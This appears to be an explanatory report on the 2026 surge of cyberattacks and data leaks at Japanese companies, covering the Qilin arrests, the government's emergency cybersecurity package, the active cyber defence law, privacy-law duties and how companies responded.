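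The dates of the October intrusions are consistent with either one attacker moving from target to target or four acting independently. Someone broke into Scala on the night of 2 October, and Burger King's intruders had access between 2 and 7 October, according to News On Japan. Data was extracted from SOURCENEXT from 9 to 11 October, and Arcadia's intruder first connected on 11 October.

Attackers can also become more active at the same time without working together, for example if many of them adopt a new tool within a few months or copy a method that has worked for others. Their break-ins would then look alike. That would explain why 瀬治山 saw a recognisable series of web breaches, while Trend Micro found no evidence that its three sets of attack servers shared an operator. Most likely, several campaigns overlapped, with at least one attacker responsible for more than one breach.

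### Arrests

The most important arrest came before the summer surge, on 26 May, when Japanese authorities detained a Russian man on holiday in Osaka. The Insider reported that German police suspect he worked for Qilin mainly as a developer and took a substantial share of the ransoms.

The German investigation began with a September 2024 attack on a logistics company in North Rhine-Westphalia, in which Qilin demanded $165,000 in bitcoin. Police secretly gained access to the group's network and the suspect's computer, learned that he planned to visit Japan and alerted the Japanese authorities. Japan has no extradition treaty with Germany, but it can hand over a suspect after a court review.

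On 8 October, Japan's National Police Agency confirmed the arrest and extradition (Greig, 2026, *Japan confirms arrest of Russian Qilin operative, extradition to Germany*). Greig, citing another news outlet, dates the handover to June. The Insider and 三村 (2026), in *ランサムウェア グループ Qilinの中核メンバーとされるロシア人、日本からドイツへ引き渡し*, both date it to 2 October, which is more likely because the first reports appeared within days of it.

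On 8 July, Japanese police also arrested an 18-year-old company employee over the January 2025 attack on the internet café operator Kaikatsu Frontier. The suspect was in high school at the time of the attack and denied part of the allegations, according to Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026). The police had already arrested a high-school student over the same attack. Neither the Osaka arrest nor the Kaikatsu arrests concerned a 2026 attack on a Japanese company.

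Qilin continued its attacks after the arrest of an alleged developer. Greig reported that researchers attributed 127 attacks worldwide in July to the group. Ransomware hit Keio while the suspect was in custody. In its statement to JNN, Qilin would not say whether he was a member, but it said pressure from investigators had never made it stop and predicted more attacks on Japanese companies and government agencies. By November, it had claimed at least 365 victims in three months, according to the news site Krebs on Security (2026), which also traced the group's administrator to Russia.

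German authorities have identified three other leading members of Qilin and believe they are also in Russia. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens, so any of the three who hold citizenship are unlikely to face a German court unless they travel abroad, as the suspect in Osaka did.

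## How did the government, regulators and companies respond?

The government's main response was an emergency package that ministers adopted on 6 November 2026. It provided about ¥10 billion ($63 million) in immediate funding and included plans for several new teams of specialists, one of which started work on 27 November. The package is a plan for ministries, not a law. The reporting duty in Japan's new cyber defence law probably still does not cover most of the retailers and restaurants that lost customer data. Companies took services offline to update them and looked for outside help, and some stopped keeping personal data they did not need.

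### Plans from before the surge

Japan already had plans for AI-assisted attacks, but they were meant to protect organisations such as telecom companies, banks and hospitals. In December 2025 the cabinet adopted a five-year strategy for the police, the Defence Ministry and the Self-Defense Forces (Japan's military) to work together to stop critical attacks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts New Cybersecurity Strategy* (2025). The strategy focused mainly on attacks backed by China, Russia and North Korea, but also listed AI as a growing risk.

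On 18 May 2026 the government added measures for infrastructure operators in 15 sectors because of the rapid progress of AI, especially Anthropic's model Claude Mythos (Jiji Press, *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). Under the plan, operators and government bodies were to install fixes promptly, use several layers of defence and prepare for incidents, according to a summary by the health ministry (厚生労働省, *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*). This would also have been good advice for many of the companies breached that summer, but those that weren't infrastructure operators, such as a karaoke chain, had little reason to read it.

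### Warnings in October

The National Cybersecurity Office addressed its 9 October notice to any business that handles large amounts of personal or sensitive data, according to ケータイ Watch's *国家サイバー統括室、相次ぐ不正アクセスによる情報漏えいを受け対策強化を要請* (2026). The office also wrote that security was no longer a problem for IT departments alone, INTERNET Watch reported.

Its advice was basic. Stanciuc lists updating security software, using strong passwords and tightening security among suppliers, and a warning that some attackers pose as people defending against cyberattacks. Updates and strong passwords help against known flaws and guessed logins, but they don't fix a company website that fails to check who is asking for data, the kind of mistake 瀬治山 found attackers looking for. A 13 October notice from NICT, a government research institute, came closer to that problem by warning that attackers were studying Android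 apps to find a way into the servers behind them, according to the National Cybersecurity Office's list of notices.

After the theft of licence images from Times Car, the financial regulator told banks to accept only identity documents with a chip, such as passports and My Number cards (Japan's national identity cards). A bank that reads the chip checks data that a photograph of the card does not contain, so a stolen image is not enough to open an account. Criminals could still use stolen images to fool a lender or phone company that accepts photographs.

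The stolen licence images explain the Japanese rule about licences much better than attacks on foreign banks do. Martins connects the regulator's warning with reports that hackers had used AI to break into nine banks, but those banks were in South Korea.

On 16 October, in response to the breach at Arcadia, internal affairs minister Hisayuki Fujii told local governments to have several ways of sending disaster information so that they would not depend on one provider, Sim and Teo reported. A city following this advice has to check who runs each channel, because Arcadia's systems fed several of them.

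### What the ruling party asked for

The Liberal Democratic Party's cybersecurity headquarters met on 9 October, when Masaaki Taira declared an emergency and the government briefed the group on the breaches. It finished its proposals on 20 October and took them to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi three days later. 春夏冬's *自民サイバー戦略本部、高市首相に提言 官邸主導の「サイバー対処本部」設置を要求* (2026) covers the proposals, which call for a cyber response headquarters led by the prime minister's office.

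The party warned of an "AI cyber saturation attack", in which AI exploits weaknesses in so many systems at once that defenders cannot keep up. Its main request was for a "cyber response headquarters" led from the prime minister's office, with the National Cybersecurity Office as its secretariat. After a serious attack, the headquarters would meet quickly and push every ministry to act. The party also made separate requests for 11 ministries and agencies.

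Takaichi told the party that she would build the necessary system, led by her office, according to 洪聖斐's *自民黨示警「網路有事前夜」 日本將設緊急指揮中心* (2026), which draws on the newspaper Sankei. Her later decisions match some of the party's requests more closely than others.

| The party's request | The government's response by 27 November |
|---|---|
| A cyber response headquarters | Meetings of ministers under Takaichi from 26 October, but no mention of a headquarters in her statement of 6 November |
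| "Top gun" security experts on market-level pay | A "top gun" team, with no new pay system announced alongside it |
| AI checks of government systems | About ¥2 billion for checks |
| Considering whether to make My Number cards compulsory | Wider use of the cards for identity checks |
| Considering the use of domestic communications data | A study of how to analyse suspicious traffic to private companies |
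| Rules on how long companies keep identity images | A revision of the privacy regulator's security guidelines, with a call to delete unneeded data |

Fujii answered his ministry's part of the list on the day the party delivered it. He referred most of the questions about telecom companies and hijacked devices to two study groups, one due to finish around the end of 2026 and the other around the summer of 2027. He also promised to seek money for quantum cryptography, which protects data in transit from eavesdropping. The ministry's budget request for quantum communications is ¥28.8 billion, up from ¥2.2 billion the year before. That may be a sensible long-term investment, but it has little to do with this wave, because in the breaches that companies have explained, the intruders took data from servers rather than intercepting it in transit.

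### The emergency package

Takaichi held the first ministerial meeting on 26 October and promised a package by the end of the following week. She told ministers to collect information from victims in every industry they oversee, not only infrastructure, according to her office's record of the meeting (2026). Ministers adopted the package 11 days after the meeting.

The package has four parts: basic security, including the use of AI; information and investigation; action against attacks; and help for victims. The web developer Jxck describes the measures in *「サイバーセキュリティ緊急対策パッケージ」の中身* (2026). The table also shows the problem each one seems best suited to address.

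| Measure | Who is responsible | Deadline | Problem it could reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Top gun" team for AI-supported penetration tests | IPA, under the economy ministry | End of November 2026 | Mistakes that website owners have not found |
| Outreach team to advise likely targets | National Cybersecurity Office | End of November 2026 | Break-ins that companies notice late |
| Cyber rescue team | Public and private specialists | End of March 2027 | Victims without the staff to respond |
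| Joint response team | National Cybersecurity Office, police and Self-Defense Forces | None reported | Attacks that threaten national security |
| "Fast forensic force" to preserve logs | Police | None reported | Evidence that disappears before an investigation |
| Recovery and backup help for small firms | Economy ministry | None reported | Long stoppages after ransomware |
| Revised security guidelines | Privacy regulator | January 2027 (target) | Large stores of unneeded personal data |

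The rescue team is the best-known measure. The government would send it to a company or other organisation when the need was high, according to FNN's *「サイバー救援隊」を政府が新設へ* (2026). It would mainly support the organisation's first response. At Arcadia, for example, outside experts might have found the intruder's backdoor before it sent 1.4 million emails, but they could not have recovered the subscriber data that the intruder may already have copied.

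The team will also have to turn most victims away. The privacy regulator received about 52 reports of unauthorised access a day in the first half of October. Even if only one in 50 of the companies affected needed a visit, the team would get a new case every day, and recovery can take weeks. The package seems to allow for this by leaving small firms to the existing "cybersecurity helpers" service, which will now also assist with recovery and backups.

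The "top gun" team could have a wider effect because it will train private security companies and give them tools and a place to test systems with AI. Such testing suits the weaknesses in the web breaches because a tester with an AI agent can search a site for the same mistakes an attacker would, with the advantage of the owner's permission. But the owner still has to ask for a test, include the administrators' pages and fix what the tester finds.

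Jiji Press' *Japan Adopts Emergency Cybersecurity Package amid Data Breaches* (2026) reports that the government also plans to speed up discussions on forcibly blocking websites that display stolen personal information. This may be harder to carry out than the other measures. Blocking would make the data harder for casual visitors to see but would not remove copies that criminals had downloaded or sold privately.

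### Where the money goes

The cabinet took ¥9.96 billion from the national reserve fund, according to 日本時事新聞's *首相、サイバー対処能力強化法の改正検討を指示 被害報告は「数時間」目標、緊急対策は4本柱* (2026). All of it goes to government bodies.

| Recipient | Amount | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Police Agency | ¥4.12 billion | 41% | Equipment, software licences and training |
| Digital Agency | ¥3.80 billion | 38% | Security of its own systems |
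| Cabinet Secretariat | ¥2.04 billion | 21% | AI checks of important government systems |

The largest item in the police share is ¥1.58 billion for licences. About 90% of the Digital Agency's money is for GSS, a government system that intruders had already entered. More than half of the total therefore pays for checking and protecting the state's own computers. This is reasonable after the breaches at public bodies, but it will do little for the customers of private companies.

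The government needed ¥10 billion immediately for this package, and Takaichi asked the finance minister to keep working on funding for the rest. The government has not given a total. *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (Yamaguchi, 2026), an Associated Press report, described it as a ¥10 billion package, but that figure covers only the immediate need.

### What has happened since

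The government had already opened a help site on 30 October with six contact points and 11 warnings, each marked as for individuals or businesses, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府、サイバー被害の相談先と注意喚起を1ページに 個人・事業者の別を明示* (2026). On the day ministers adopted the package, the head of the National Police Agency ordered a joint investigation of the large data leaks, according to すまほん!!'s *AIにはAIで対抗を。日本政府が推奨、サイバー攻撃「緊急対策パッケージ」* (2026). This could help determine whether one group caused several leaks, since police can compare evidence that companies keep private.

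The outreach team started work on 27 November, within its deadline. It consists of dozens of officials from the National Cybersecurity Office, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Launches Unit to Advise Firms on Cyber Threats* (2026). They use intelligence from private companies and friendly countries to identify organisations that attackers have hit or may hit, then urge these organisations to check their defences.

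The outreach team is probably the measure that best fits the evidence from the attack servers. GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae found lists of target companies on these servers, and a company that learns it is on a list can check its logs before anyone has taken its data. But the team depends on somebody finding the server in time, and a company can ignore its advice. The "top gun" team was due in the same month, but Jiji Press did not mention it in its report on the outreach team.

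### The active cyber defence law

The government's strongest new powers come from two laws that parliament passed in 2025. One deals with attacks on important computers, and the other adapts existing laws to fit the first. Together they introduced "active cyber defence", which means trying to detect and stop an attacker before serious damage occurs.

**Reports from infrastructure operators.** The government designates companies that run important equipment, such as electricity and gas suppliers. Since 1 October 2026, Article 5 has required these companies to tell both their supervising ministry and the prime minister when they learn of an attack on their important computers. 日本時事新聞 explains that the first report is due "promptly" and covers only what the company knows at that point. A second is due within 30 days.

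Since the same date, the authorities have been able to enter servers that attackers use and stop the attackers from using them, a step the government calls "access and neutralisation". On 26 October, Takaichi listed this step among the options against attacks that investigators understood well enough, but she did not report that anyone had used it.

Neutralising a server could interrupt an attack in progress, but it can't undo the theft of a customer list. An attacker who loses one rented server can rent another. JPCERT/CC suspected that about 1,000 servers were bases for AI-driven attacks, so disabling a few would matter most if they held stolen data or controlled many of the others.

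The government will also be able to collect and analyse information about communications that involve foreign countries, but the chapters of the law that allow this are not due to take effect until 22 November 2027, more than a year after the surge. The law focuses on foreign traffic because attacks appear to come mostly from abroad. In 2024, 99.4% of the attack-related traffic that police observed came from foreign IP addresses, according to the National Cybersecurity Office's *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025). That figure includes traffic sent to unused addresses, so it reflects mass scanning more than successful break-ins.

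An attacker abroad can make traffic look domestic by sending it through a hijacked device in a Japanese home. This is probably one reason the ruling party wants the government to consider using domestic data as well. Using it would be a much larger step, since it could involve the ordinary communications of people in Japan. 春夏冬, who supports the party's main proposals, argues that the government would first have to specify what it intends to allow.

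### Why the law may miss most victims

A restaurant, karaoke chain or online shop does not run the kind of equipment that leads to a designation, however many customers it has. The ruling party made the same point in its proposals, describing attacks on a wide range of companies that hold personal data but are outside the infrastructure sectors. On that reading, the law did not require Yakiniku King or Tower Records to report an attack to the prime minister.

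The duty may not cover every attack on a designated company. It concerns important computers, so it would probably cover an attack on a railway's signalling but might not cover the theft of its mailing list. KDDI's breach came before the duty began.

The government can still help companies that the law does not require to report attacks. Ministries can ask for information, the outreach team can call, and the authorities may be able to act against a server that attackers use to target shops. But the government cannot rely on Article 5 to learn about those attacks. Sim and Teo concluded that the new laws in Japan and South Korea appeared inadequate against hackers abroad who target companies.

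Takaichi has asked the responsible minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, to consider revising the law. According to her office's record of the 6 November 2026 meeting, she wanted Japan to collect more information about attacks. She also asked for a study of how the National Cybersecurity Office could analyse suspicious traffic to private companies, as it already does for government bodies. The law provides for a review about three years after the communications chapters take effect, or around late 2030, four years after her request.

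She also set a target for infrastructure operators to report attacks to the government within hours if possible, and on the same day at the latest. Faster reports could help other companies that face the same method of attack. They would not help a victim discover the attack sooner, because the time is counted from when the company learns of it. KDDI, for example, took about a month to notice the intruders in its systems.

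### The personal information law

Most of the breached companies have duties under the personal information law, which applies to shops and restaurants as well as infrastructure operators. They must keep personal data secure, supervise contractors that handle it, report leaks caused by unauthorised access, and notify the people affected. Because companies must supervise their contractors, they cannot pass all their responsibility to a supplier such as Scala Communications.

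The law's penalties are light compared with the duties it imposes. The privacy regulator can demand information, inspect a company, recommend changes and issue orders. A 2020 revision of the law set the maximum fine for a company that disobeys an order at ¥100 million (about $630,000). A company that loses millions of records but obeys the regulator's orders would not pay this fine. The maximum would come to less than ¥5 a record for a leak as large as SOURCENEXT's may have been.

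The ruling party wanted the regulator to use its existing powers without hesitation when a company reports a large leak late or plays it down. It did not ask for larger fines. Stricter enforcement might improve first reports, but it could also encourage companies to give high estimates to be safe, which would make totals such as the 260 million even harder to interpret.

The planned change to the security guidelines deals with the size of the leaks. A company that has deleted its former customers' details can't lose them, whether the intruder uses AI, a stolen password or an unknown flaw. The guidelines could have more effect than any of the new teams if companies follow them.

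### What companies did

The most visible step was to switch services off. During the PHP2Shell alarm in October, banks, restaurants and a railway group suspended websites and apps while they installed fixes. This made the services unavailable for a few hours or days, but avoided the risk of a break-in during that time.

*Nach Angriffswelle in Japan wächst die Nachfrage nach Cyberabwehr* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that by 12 October technology groups were also receiving more and more requests from companies that wanted better protection. The requests do not show how much the companies went on to spend. The extra demand may have worsened the shortage of security staff in the short term, since the same specialists had to investigate breaches and advise companies that feared one.

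Some companies have started to stop holding personal data, and Jxck links the planned guidelines to this trend. Jxck cites a news report that companies were changing how they handle data even where nothing had leaked. Jxck also expects more companies to check identity electronically with the My Number card instead of collecting images of documents. If Times Car had done this, the intruders might have found no licence images to take.

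Companies rarely publish their supplier contracts, so much less is known about them. The October breaches suggest that clients would want contracts to set a deadline for reporting intrusions and a date for deleting old data, and to require backups outside the supplier's platform. A small client may find it hard to get these terms from a large cloud company. Even if a contract provides compensation, an attack can still halt a client's warehouse.

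### What critics say is missing

Yuichiro Tamaki, leader of the opposition Democratic Party for the People, thinks the new defence system may already be obsolete. On 27 October, less than four weeks after the main powers took effect, he proposed an "active cyber defence 2.0", according to 日本時事新聞's *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起 攻撃型AIに備える「2.0」* (2026). He argued that attackers' AI works without restrictions, which puts defenders at a disadvantage. Takaichi's order to consider revising the law partly addresses his proposal, but it included no bill or date.

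The Constitutional Democratic Party, the largest opposition group to take up the issue formally, called an emergency meeting on 28 October and examined draft proposals, but had not published them a day later, according to 春夏冬's *立憲、サイバー攻撃で政調全体会議を緊急開催 政府への提言案を審査* (2026).

日本時事新聞 criticized the reporting rules for saying "promptly" without setting a time limit, which lets each operator interpret the word differently. Takaichi asked people only to aim for a few hours, and the newspaper wanted the limit written into the rules. This seems fair, because the first report covers only what an operator already knows. Takaichi has not said whether she would change the rules or only the practice.

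Jxck complains that the package creates several teams with similar names without explaining what skills each will have or how far its help will go. A company under attack could reasonably wonder whether to call the police, IPA, its ministry or the rescue team. The government says a victim should get the necessary support wherever it asks first, as Takaichi instructed on 26 October.

Jxck nevertheless approved of putting basic security first, since many of the known breaches involved design mistakes or software that nobody had updated. The government also acknowledged in the package that basic measures had been inadequate in many of the recent leaks. It is addressing this mainly through advice, testing and guidelines, so a retailer outside the infrastructure sectors can still decide whether to pay for a penetration test.
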